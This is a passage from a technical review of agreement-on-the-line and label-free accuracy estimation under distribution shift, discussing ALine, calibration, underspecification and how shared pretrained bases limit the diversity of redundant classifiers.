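|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 95% | 0.5 | 92.4% | 76% |
| Shared cue noisier | 85.1% | 0.8 | 88.3% | 39% |
| Private cues noisier | 85.1% | 0.2 | 77.0% | 77% |

Accuracy falls equally in both cases, but the comparator loses about half its power in one and none in the other. ID tests cannot distinguish the cases in advance, because the pair and its ID results are the same in both. The comparator's loss depends on whether the shift affects something the channels share.

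*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that the shape of the noise matters in deep networks. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to unlabelled data from the new distribution, for instance by recomputing the averages and variances that its layers use to normalise their inputs. Kim and colleagues compared the ID and OOD features just before each network's final linear layer, using CIFAR-10 photographs with added Gaussian noise as the OOD data. An adaptation method called TENT raised the average cosine similarity between the ID and OOD class covariances from 0.75 to 0.97, where 1 means the same shape. For the class averages, it raised the similarity from 0.69 to 0.99. After adaptation, the shift in the features was therefore close to a pure change of scale.

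The linear relationships also returned, with R² rising from 0.39 to 1.0 for accuracy and from 0.18 to 1.0 for agreement. The change in feature scale predicted a slope of 0.753 for the accuracy line, and the fitted slope was 0.778. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across datasets because the networks were tested on the same corrupted images before and after the intervention. However, Kim and colleagues checked only the conditions for accuracy and did not measure similarity scores between networks, so the experiment does not explain why agreement also recovered.

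The formula for $\rho$ also implies that networks can have very different weights and still behave alike, because only differences along directions in which the data vary affect their answers. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested a closely related measure on linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property such as truthfulness from a language model's internal activations. They compared each probe with a reference probe trained on the shifted data, weighting the comparison by the covariance of those data. The weighted similarity predicted how well the probe separated the two classes on the shifted data, with an R² of at least 0.93 in all eight conditions. The ordinary cosine between the weights was a much weaker predictor, with an R² as low as 0.06. The method cannot replace a monitor because the reference probe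 needs labelled OOD data, but the results suggest that the distance between two channels' weights is a poor measure of their diversity after a shift.

### Can agreement follow a line when accuracy does not?

The worst outcome for an engineer without labels would be for agreements to fall on a line when accuracies do not. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter prove a bound meant to rule this out. They split the deviation of a pair's agreement from the line into three parts: the curvature already present under a pure scale shift, the part due to the classifiers' own accuracies deviating from the line, and the part due to the change in $\rho$. The bound concerns the part due to accuracy.

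Let the classifier furthest from the accuracy line have probit ID accuracy $z_{\text{bad}}$ and lie a distance $|\delta|$ from the line after the shift. In at least one pair, the part of the agreement deviation due to accuracy is then no smaller than

$$\left[\,2\Phi\!\left(m\sqrt{z_*^2 - z_{\text{bad}}^2}\right) - 1\right]|\delta|$$

If the best classifier has 99% ID accuracy, the bad one has 95% and $m = 0.6$, this is about two thirds of $|\delta|$. The proof uses the fact that a classifier's agreement with a perfect classifier equals its accuracy. Its agreement with a very good classifier is close to its accuracy, and so reflects most of the bad classifier's deviation.

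The result depends on several assumptions:

- The classifiers are mixtures of the best classifier and random directions, and the collection contains the best one.
- The worst classifier is better than chance on ID data and does worse after the shift than the line predicts.
- The other two parts of the deviation do not cancel the part due to accuracy, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The pair that reveals the problem includes the best classifier, which lies on the accuracy line by definition. A redundant system has no such classifier to compare against. If both of its channels fall below the line for the same reason, they can agree with each other throughout, and the bound offers no protection.

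#### Random features

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, found lines for disagreement without clear lines for error. They studied random features models, which are two-layer networks that keep their random initial weights in the first layer and train only the second. The models predict numbers, so disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' outputs, and error is also squared. The shift they studied changes the covariance of Gaussian inputs.

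In this setting, Lee and colleagues proved that OOD disagreement is an exact linear function of ID disagreement as the number of random features varies. The proof assumes more random features than training examples and no regularisation. This line has the same slope as the line for error, but the intercepts can differ. The result fits the 2022 experiments, where random feature models had similar slopes on some shifts. With regularisation the relation holds only approximately, and with fewer features than examples it is not linear.

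The linear relation also depends on how the two models differ. It holds if they have different random weights, whether or not they share training data, but fails if they share the random weights and differ only in their data. Lee and colleagues also found that disagreement due to random weights alone vanishes as the networks become very wide, while disagreement due to different training data remains. In this theory, random initialisation therefore gives developers less diversity when the models are wider.

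Lee and colleagues then trained such models on 1,000 images from each of three datasets and tested them on shifted images. Disagreement followed a linear trend in all three, but error showed no clear one, especially on reduced ImageNet pictures with added corruption and on the tissue images of Camelyon17. They attribute this to a change in how labels relate to inputs, which affects error but cannot affect disagreement. This is the false reassurance that the bound was meant to exclude, but the setting does not meet the bound's assumptions. Deep networks did not show this pattern on Camelyon17, where agreement and accuracy both fitted a line poorly, though no theorem rules it out for them.

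### The explanation from similar mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) explain the accuracy line without assuming Gaussian data or linear classifiers. They start by observing that models tend to get the same inputs right. For any two models, they define the dominance probability as the share of inputs that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

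Similar mistakes produce a line only if the shift is also limited. Otherwise, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could have a dominance probability of zero before and after a shift and still end up at 50%, 90% and 90%. Three models can be right or wrong on an input in eight combinations, and Mania and Sra require six of these to keep roughly the same probability. Between ImageNet and its new test set, ImageNetV2, none of these probabilities fell by more than 31% or rose by more than 38%, apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point.

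Together, the two conditions keep accuracies near a line. Mania and Sra calculated how far the middle of three models with those accuracies could be from the line through the other two, under a shift of the size measured for ImageNetV2. The limit is 5.5 percentage points if the dominance probabilities are zero and 8.4 points if they are 5%. If the models err independently, the limit is 16.3 points.

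For two equally accurate channels on a two-class task, the disagreement rate is exactly twice the dominance probability. A lower dominance probability makes the accuracies more predictable, but it also means that comparing the channels can expose fewer errors. Successfully engineering channels to fail on different inputs therefore weakens one of the two conditions that keep their accuracies on a line.

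Mania and Sra leave open why models make similar mistakes, but suggest the training data and the type of model as possible causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that language models shared more wrong answers if they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers. These are associations, but they suggest that different designs only partly prevent shared errors, and that channels' errors may grow more alike as the channels improve.

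Mania and Sra leave two combinations out of their condition, the inputs that all three models get right and those that all three get wrong. They can ignore these because a change in either moves all three accuracies in the same direction by the same amount, which keeps the points on a line. A shift can therefore turn many inputs that every model got right into inputs that they all get wrong without disturbing the accuracy line.

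## How well does agreement predict accuracy on data without labels?

An engineer with unlabelled data from a new setting can count how often two networks disagree, but not how often they are wrong. The simplest way to estimate the error rate is to assume that it equals the disagreement rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture twice on the same images with different random seeds. On in-distribution test data, the two networks disagreed about as often as each was wrong.

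The definitions don't require disagreement to match the error rate. Jiang and Baek (2022) point out in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that it could be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. One might expect two runs on the same data to make mostly the same mistakes, which would put disagreement well below the error rate. Doran and Reif's pair of digit classifiers also happen to fit the pattern, since they disagreed on 46 images and made an average of 45.5 errors.

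If the equality held, a comparator checking two equally accurate networks against each other would also expose at least half of each one's errors. This follows from the earlier identity for disagreement.

Disagreement between two networks only approximates their error rate. For pairs trained on the same data, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so a pair that disagrees on 10% of inputs would typically have an error rate of 10% to 13%.

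Jiang and colleagues also tried the estimator under distribution shift, using PACS, which has images of the same seven classes in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. When the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement came close to the error rate in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

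### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality holds when the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. Suppose a share $q$ of the runs label an image "pedestrian" and the rest label it "no pedestrian". Two runs picked at random then disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. The ensemble is calibrated if a share $q$ of all images with this split really contain a pedestrian. A random run can then be wrong by answering "pedestrian" when there is none or "no pedestrian" when there is one. Each error has probability $q(1-q)$, so the total probability of error is $2q(1-q)$, the same as the probability of disagreement.

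With $q = 0.9$, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 18%. Suppose that after a shift the runs still split 90 to 10, but only 70% of these images contain a pedestrian. Disagreement stays at 18%, while the error rate rises to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%.

For more than two classes, the theorem needs only that calibration holds when all classes are pooled. It also shows that the expected error and disagreement rates differ by at most the ensemble's calibration error. The proof makes no assumption about the architecture or where the test data come from. But it concerns averages over all training runs, and Jiang and Baek say that nobody has yet explained why a single pair of runs is usually enough.

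Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone with the labels can measure the error rate directly. Without them, an engineer has to assume that calibration carries over from the old data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the CIFAR-10 test set and CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. They started with the images that caused the least disagreement and gradually added those that caused more. Calibration worsened on both test sets as they did so, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The bound is therefore loosest when disagreement is high, which is when an engineer would most want to rely on it.

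In the same experiment, however, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relationship was more robust than the theory behind it.

Engineered diversity can make the estimator wrong even before any shift. The more diverse of the two pairs compared earlier had 5% error but 8% disagreement in distribution, so the estimator was off by three percentage points there and by almost four on CIFAR-10.1. An estimator for diverse channels has to account for the gap between agreement and accuracy that they already had in testing.

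### How ALine works

ALine, the method that Baek and colleagues built on agreement-on-the-line, makes this allowance. The simple version, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled ID data, and each pair's agreement on both the ID data and the unlabelled new data.
2. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a straight line through the pairs by least squares. This gives a slope $\hat a$ and an intercept $\hat b$.
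3. Put the probit of each network's ID accuracy into the line and convert the result back to a percentage.

ALine-S uses the new data only to find the line. ALine-D also uses how far each pair's own agreement fell. For networks $i$ and $j$, it sets

$$\frac{z_i + z_j}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD agreement}_{ij}) + \hat a\left[\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID acc}_i) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{ID acc}_j)}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{ID agreement}_{ij})\right]$$

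where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the unknown OOD accuracies in probits. The term in square brackets is the pair's original difference between accuracy and agreement. Each pair supplies one equation, and least squares finds the accuracies that fit them all best. With two networks there is one equation for two unknowns, so ALine-D needs at least three.

Suppose three networks have ID accuracies of 95%, 93% and 90%, and their agreements are as follows:

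| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | In probits: ID, OOD | Mean OOD accuracy of the pair, in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 94% | 85% | 1.555, 1.036 | 1.041 |
| 1 and 3 | 92% | 82% | 1.405, 0.915 | 0.967 |
| 2 and 3 | 91% | 80% | 1.341, 0.842 | 0.875 |

The line through the three pairs has a slope of about 0.89 and an intercept of about −0.35. For networks 1 and 2, the mean probit of ID accuracy is 1.560, and the probit of their agreement is 1.555. ALine-D multiplies the difference by the slope and adds the result to 1.036, which gives the 1.041 in the last column.

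With three networks, the equations have an exact solution. The value for network 1 is the sum of the values for the two pairs that contain it, minus the value for the third pair: 1.041 + 0.967 − 0.875 = 1.133, which converts to a predicted accuracy of 87.1%. The same steps give 82.9% for network 2 and 78.9% for network 3.

ALine-S gives 86.9%, 83.4% and 78.7%. The largest change is for network 2, because both of its pairs agree slightly less on the new data than the line predicts. ALine-D therefore estimates that network 2 has lost more accuracy than its ID result suggests.

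### How large the errors are

Baek and colleagues compared ALine with rival estimators on the networks they had used to find the line. One rival was disagreement taken directly as the error rate. Another was average thresholded confidence, which needs only one network. It finds the confidence level that a share of ID inputs equal to the network's accuracy exceeds, and then takes the share of new inputs above that level as the estimate. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated accuracies, in percentage points:

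| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | Thresholded confidence | Disagreement as error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10C, fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10C, snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10C, saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
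| RxRx1 (cell images, new batches) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue, new hospital) | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (new camera traps) | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

ALine-D predicts accuracy better than plain disagreement on every shift, often by a wide margin. Its lead over thresholded confidence is small on most of the shifts where the linear trend holds, and thresholded confidence does better on ImageNetV2. Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D surpasses earlier methods even where the trend doesn't hold. This is true on Camelyon17, but on iWildCam, using the network's average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 4.46 points, slightly below ALine-D's 4.95.

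An engineer can detect the last two cases in advance because the agreements do not fall on a line. This check fails on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreements fit a line closely but the estimates are almost four points off because the agreement line differs from the accuracy line. On all six shifts with a close fit, the agreement line was above the accuracy line over most of the range, so ALine's errors there tend to be overestimates of accuracy.

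A system with two channels can use snapshots saved during training as the additional models ALine-D needs. When Baek and colleagues applied ALine-D to the snapshots of a single training run, the mean error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. These errors are nearly twice those with separately trained networks, but using snapshots requires no extra training.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

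Agreement ignores how sure the networks are. If one gives "cat" a probability of 99% and the other 60%, they agree as fully as if both had given 99%. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, replaced the comparison of answers with measures of distance between the two networks' probabilities. The most successful was the Hellinger distance,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p'_k}\right)^2}$$

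where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to class $k$. It runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. In the cat example, with two classes, it is about 0.41.

Schirmer and colleagues replaced ordinary disagreement in ALine-D with the Hellinger distance and tested 19 networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. On 22 shifts where every measure followed a line closely, the Hellinger version had the smallest percentage error 17 times, but most of these shifts were mild corruptions. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, its median error was 10.15%, against 8.05% for ordinary disagreement. They also define error to match each measure, as the distance between a network's probabilities and the correct answer, so a good Hellinger estimate describes that distance rather than how often the network is wrong.

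*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applies a related idea to single answers from language models. A second model computes the probability it would have given to each token in the first model's answer. A low average probability counts as disagreement, so the second model doesn't need to write its own answer.

### A test on 29 datasets

Most studies of these estimators use corrupted images and rebuilt test sets, where the linear relationship tends to hold. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They scored each method by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the method ranks the models correctly by accuracy and −1 when it reverses the order. They attribute the agreement method to Baek and colleagues but explain some of its results using the simpler idea that disagreement equals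 error.

| Test set | What changes | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New test set | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| RxRx1 | New laboratory batches | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | −0.530 | 0.052 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 |

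Agreement scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. But it failed severely on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and on Camelyon17. On both, an engineer who chose the model with the highest estimated accuracy would tend to choose a poor one.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on datasets such as CelebA to spurious correlations. Most of the blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so networks learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair and confidently misclassify a test set of blond men. To check that small subgroups alone were not the cause, Yu and colleagues split PACS by class, which creates subgroups without such a misleading cue. With this split, the agreement method's rank correlations were between 0.677 and 0.916.

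When some networks rely on the same cue, ranking networks by agreement can put the most accurate one last. Suppose networks A and B rely on the cue and are right on the same 20% of the photographs. Network C has learned more about hair and is right on 60%, including those 20%. A and B always agree, but C agrees with each of them on only 60% of the photographs, the 20% that all three get right and the 40% that all three get wrong.

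Some caution is needed with the exact figures for the subgroup datasets. The CelebA test set has only 180 images and the benchmark ranks 30 networks on it, so chance affects both the measured accuracies and their order. Camelyon17 has 85,054 test images and 90 networks, so chance is a much less likely explanation there. A method that starts from ID accuracy could also be affected by the reversed trend that Teney and colleagues found on that dataset.

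Yu and colleagues also found that agreement can rank networks well even when they are poorly calibrated. Calibration error was much higher on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings, yet the rank correlation was 0.979 on RxRx1 and 0.926 on ImageNet-R. This is consistent with the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, in which calibration is sufficient but not necessary. Ranking networks correctly is also easier than estimating their error rates, since a mistake that affects all the estimates equally doesn't change the order. However, Schirmer and colleagues found that across corruptions of the CIFAR images, both the agreement and accuracy trends weakened as calibration error grew. Poor calibration may therefore be a sign, though not a reliable one, that agreement will predict accuracy poorly.

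### Ranking networks and noticing that one has degraded

A rank correlation of 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C means that the method ranked 57 networks almost correctly by their accuracy on the same corrupted images. This helps someone choose a network for a new setting. The operator of a redundant system already has the networks and wants to know whether their accuracy has dropped. The ranking may not show this, because it could stay the same even if fog halved every network's accuracy.

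Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested twelve single-network scores on two separate tasks, ranking different networks by accuracy and tracking one network's accuracy as the data changes. Success on one task did not guarantee success on the other. Thresholded confidence ranked networks on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994, but it explained only 41% of the variation in one ConvNeXt's accuracy across corruptions of ImageNet. A measure of how evenly a network spreads its answers over the classes tracked single networks well, with an average R² of 0.914, but its average rank correlation between networks was only 0.529.

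Deng and colleagues did not include agreement between networks. The closest evidence comes from Baek and colleagues, who tested one ResNet18 on all the corruptions and severity levels of CIFAR-10C and used 29 other networks to fit the lines. ALine-D's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the ResNet18's real accuracy, and an R² of 0.974. Agreement can thus track a single network's accuracy closely, at least under corruption and with many other networks for comparison. This result does not establish whether it would do so with only two or three channels, or when the channels share a misleading cue.

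Shared biases can also make a ranking by agreement look more reliable than it is. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well four commercial models read the direction of symbols on eye charts. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the majority answer had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. But the models shared a tendency to answer "right", and every symbol on one chart pointed right. Agreement and accuracy would match on that chart whether or not the models could read the symbols.

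Some work on deployed systems monitors a single network without using agreement. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a radar detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the mix of classes in its training data. Most of the estimates were within ten percentage points of the true rate. Estimates this accurate can reveal a collapse in performance, but not a rise in the error rate from 5% to 12%.

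### What it takes to do better

No method can estimate accuracy without labels under every shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a proof for one kind of guarantee by comparing two possible settings with identical inputs but different correct labels. Any method that uses only the inputs gives the same result in both. The same argument applies to agreement, because two networks will agree equally often in both settings even if they are mostly right in one and mostly wrong in the other. A better estimator needs an assumption that links the new data to the old, or information from another source.

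*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, a method that compares a network with CLIP, which was trained on much broader data and so may not share the network's biases. FRAP first rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the network's overall confidence. It then mixes the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how closely the network's output matches the mixture. A threshold from labelled ID data converts these scores into an estimated error rate.

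Across 18 groups of shifts, FRAP's accuracy estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 14.87 for disagreement between training runs. The best competing method, which uses one network's confidence and its spread of answers, was off by 6.72. The comparison did not include ALine. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the output of CLIP, the outside model, with random probabilities, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.10 points, slightly below the 8.45 for thresholded confidence. Most of FRAP's improvement over disagreement therefore seems to come from the network's own confidence and the threshold rather than from CLIP.

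Other recent methods need only one network. *ALSA* uses a network's raw output scores, and it beat every method it was compared with on subgroup shifts such as Waterbirds, where bird species and background are correlated. Agreement's rank correlation on the Waterbirds test in ODP-Bench was only 0.473. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects a network's confidence separately for each class, so that common classes do not hide overconfidence on rare ones.

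A more cautious approach is to look for an upper limit on the error rate. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed network on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two disagreement rates. If the critic disagrees with the network on 3% of old inputs and 21% of new ones, the discrepancy is 18 points. If the network's error rate on old data is 5%, the upper limit on new data is 23%, plus an allowance for sampling error.

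The bound holds if the critic's discrepancy with the network is at least as large as the correct labels' discrepancy with it. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because they trained the critic to make its discrepancy large, whereas nobody chose the correct labels for that purpose. The assumption can't be confirmed without labels, which is why they call the bound "almost" provable.

Where old and new data overlap, the critic has to both agree and disagree with the network on similar inputs. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, address this conflict by training classifiers to tell old data from new and using them to estimate the overlap. They assume that disagreement on new data in the overlap should be no higher than on old data. On a wide range of benchmarks, their method gave valid bounds that were closer to the true error rates.

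## Do random differences in training still cause disagreement after a shift?

The easiest way to engineer diversity is to train the same network design several times with different random seeds. A seed can determine the initial weights, the order of the training data or the subset of the data that each network receives. This method doesn't steer the networks towards different errors, but they can still disagree after a shift because the training data rarely determine everything that a network learns.

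D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ID test data. Those networks may rely on different features, and ID accuracy does not measure this difference. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. It adds that a network can do well on shifted data by accident.

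### Equal on test data, different after a shift

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on data for a particular task, so all 30 copies started from the same network.

Within each group, in-distribution accuracies had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation among the ResNet-50s was 2.4 points, around a mean accuracy of 19.7%. Among the BiT networks, it reached 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast, where the mean was 46.2%. Accuracies varied much less when brightness changed, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

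The study also measured disagreement on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. The last column of the table is a lower bound calculated from the other figures. If a BiT network is wrong on 48.0% of images and disagrees with the other network in its pair on 25.3%, then both give the same wrong answer on at least 22.7%.

| Networks | Disagreement on ImageNet (same classes) | Disagreement on ObjectNet | Error rate on ObjectNet | Silent failures on ObjectNet, at least |
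|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 24.5% | 50.9% | 74.1% | 23.2% |
| BiT, fine-tuned from one base | 9.4% | 25.3% | 48.0% | 22.7% |

Random differences in training still caused disagreement after the shift in both groups, and disagreement more than doubled. But the BiT pairs disagreed only about half as often as each network was wrong. Although BiT is far more accurate than the ResNet-50s, the lower bound on its silent failures is almost the same.

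Some differences between networks appeared only after the shift. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease from one base, changing only the random initial weights for fine-tuning. They compared the calibration of two in detail and found it nearly identical on images from each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different on a fifth type absent from the training data.

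#### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an even wider spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ID data, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of networks agreed on 93.1% of examples. All 100 networks got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, about a third of the errors that an average network made.

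The OOD test used sentence pairs that a network cannot solve by shortcuts such as matching words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs that swap the subject and object like this, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. If a redundant pair of networks contained the best and the worst, they would disagree on about two thirds of these inputs.

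On other sentence pairs, nearly all the networks made the same mistake, despite being trained with 100 different random seeds. From "the senators were helped by the managers", they inferred that the senators helped the managers. Accuracy on such passive sentences ranged from 0% to 4%, averaging 1%. The OOD test has only two possible answers, so two networks with average accuracy could disagree on at most about 2% of these inputs, while each was wrong on 99%.

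*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that a later analysis of the same networks found the successful and unsuccessful ones in different basins of the loss landscape (regions of weights that all fit the training data well). This suggests that the two groups reached separate solutions.

McCoy and colleagues varied the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data together, so their experiment cannot show which of the two caused the networks to diverge.

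### Which kind of randomness matters

Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, separated the sources of randomness. They started from a single pretrained base and made groups of networks that differed in only one of three ways:

- The final layer, or head, started from different random weights.
- The networks received the same training data in a different order.
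- Each network trained on its own random 10% of the data.

They also stopped training at different points so that each group would have the range of accuracies needed to fit a line. For images, they froze a version of CLIP and trained only a linear head on its features. For language, they updated all the weights of GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, two small language models, but with a very low learning rate.

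With different random heads, agreement and accuracy followed nearly the same line. With different data orders or subsets, agreement also followed a line, but one closer to the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement. In those networks, agreement fell less than accuracy after the shift.

How far agreement falls under a shift affects how many errors a comparator can expose. Suppose two networks on a two-class task each have 95% accuracy and agree on 95% of ID inputs, so that comparing them exposes half of each network's errors. A shift then reduces their accuracy to 80%. If agreement follows the accuracy line, it also falls to 80%, and the comparator still exposes half of the errors. If agreement stays on the diagonal, it remains at 95%. The networks are then wrong together on 17.5% of inputs, and the comparator exposes one eighth of each network's errors. The lines that Saxena and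 colleagues measured for data order and subsets lie between these two cases.

The same mismatch spoils estimates of accuracy. Saxena and colleagues applied ALine-D, the agreement-based estimator described earlier, to each group. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a network with 50% accuracy counts as a 10% error. (For the two question-answering tests, the score is F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.)

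| What differs between the networks | CIFAR-10C | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | SNLI (sentence inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Data order | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Data subsets | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

Random heads give the lowest error in every column, though the advantage on SNLI is small. Their 14.64% error on CIFAR-10C comes mostly from four of the 19 corruptions (three kinds of noise and glass blur), where errors ranged from 37% to 66%. The average error on the other 15 was 5.44%. The agreements fitted a line less closely on the four high-error corruptions, so an engineer could have excluded them without labels.

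An engineer could not have excluded the groups with different data orders or subsets in this way. On pixelated images, Saxena and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and the R² for agreement was at least 0.97 for all three sources of randomness. When networks are too similar, their agreements fall close to a line, so the fit looks trustworthy even though the slope is wrong. A harmless shift would also produce a slope near 1, so someone without labels may conclude that little has changed.

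#### How general the result is

Saxena and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes through the data. Agreement followed the accuracy line whether the networks differed in initial weights, data order or data subset. They report this comparison for only one shift, the snow corruption. The result fits the broader 2022 results of Baek and colleagues, whose networks had mostly trained for a long time from separate starts.

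The advantage of random heads also varies among fine-tuned networks. When Saxena and colleagues updated all of CLIP's weights instead of only the head, the average error on CIFAR-10C was 29.37% with random heads, 33.57% with data subsets and 69.98% with different data orders. Even random heads no longer gave good estimates. For BERT, different data orders worked almost as well as random heads. With linear heads on a frozen GPT2-Medium, data subsets gave the lowest error on SNLI, 5.3% compared with 5.9% for random heads.

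When GPT2 wrote its answers to questions word by word instead of marking them in the passage, agreement followed the accuracy line for all three groups, so each source of randomness created enough disagreement. This setup has no new head, so the networks in the first group differed in the random starting weights of small added matrices. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the huge number of possible outputs already creates enough diversity. If so, part of the disagreement may come from different wordings and different wrong answers to the same question, rather than from networks failing on different questions.

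### Why a shared base keeps networks alike

Light fine-tuning changes a pretrained network only slightly, and training only a linear head does not change the base at all. Saxena and colleagues propose that on unfamiliar inputs such networks may "revert back" to their pretrained behaviour. Because the networks share that behaviour, they would then give the same answers, even if the ID training data had made them differ on familiar inputs.

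The proposal explains why data order and subsets have so little effect, but it does not by itself explain why a random head helps. The Gaussian theory, in which classifiers differ by their random directions, suggests a reason. Heads with different random starts keep some of their initial differences if training is short. Heads that start from the same weights and are trained on reshuffled data differ little, so their similarity score would be close to 1, too high for agreement to follow the accuracy line. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Saxena and colleagues offer no theory.

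*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows why sharing a base can raise the joint failure rate even when fine-tuning runs are independent. For a given input, let $q_B$ be the probability that a network fine-tuned from base $B$ is wrong. If $k$ networks share one randomly chosen base, they are all wrong with probability $\mathbb{E}[q_B^k]$. If each network's base is chosen independently, the probability is $(\mathbb{E}[q_B])^k$, which is never larger.

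Suppose half of all possible bases lead to an error 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two networks with separate bases are both wrong 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Two networks with a shared base are both wrong (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of the time. A developer who has a bad base gains little from another fine-tuning run, because the new network will also be wrong 90% of the time.

#### Heads and adapters on one backbone

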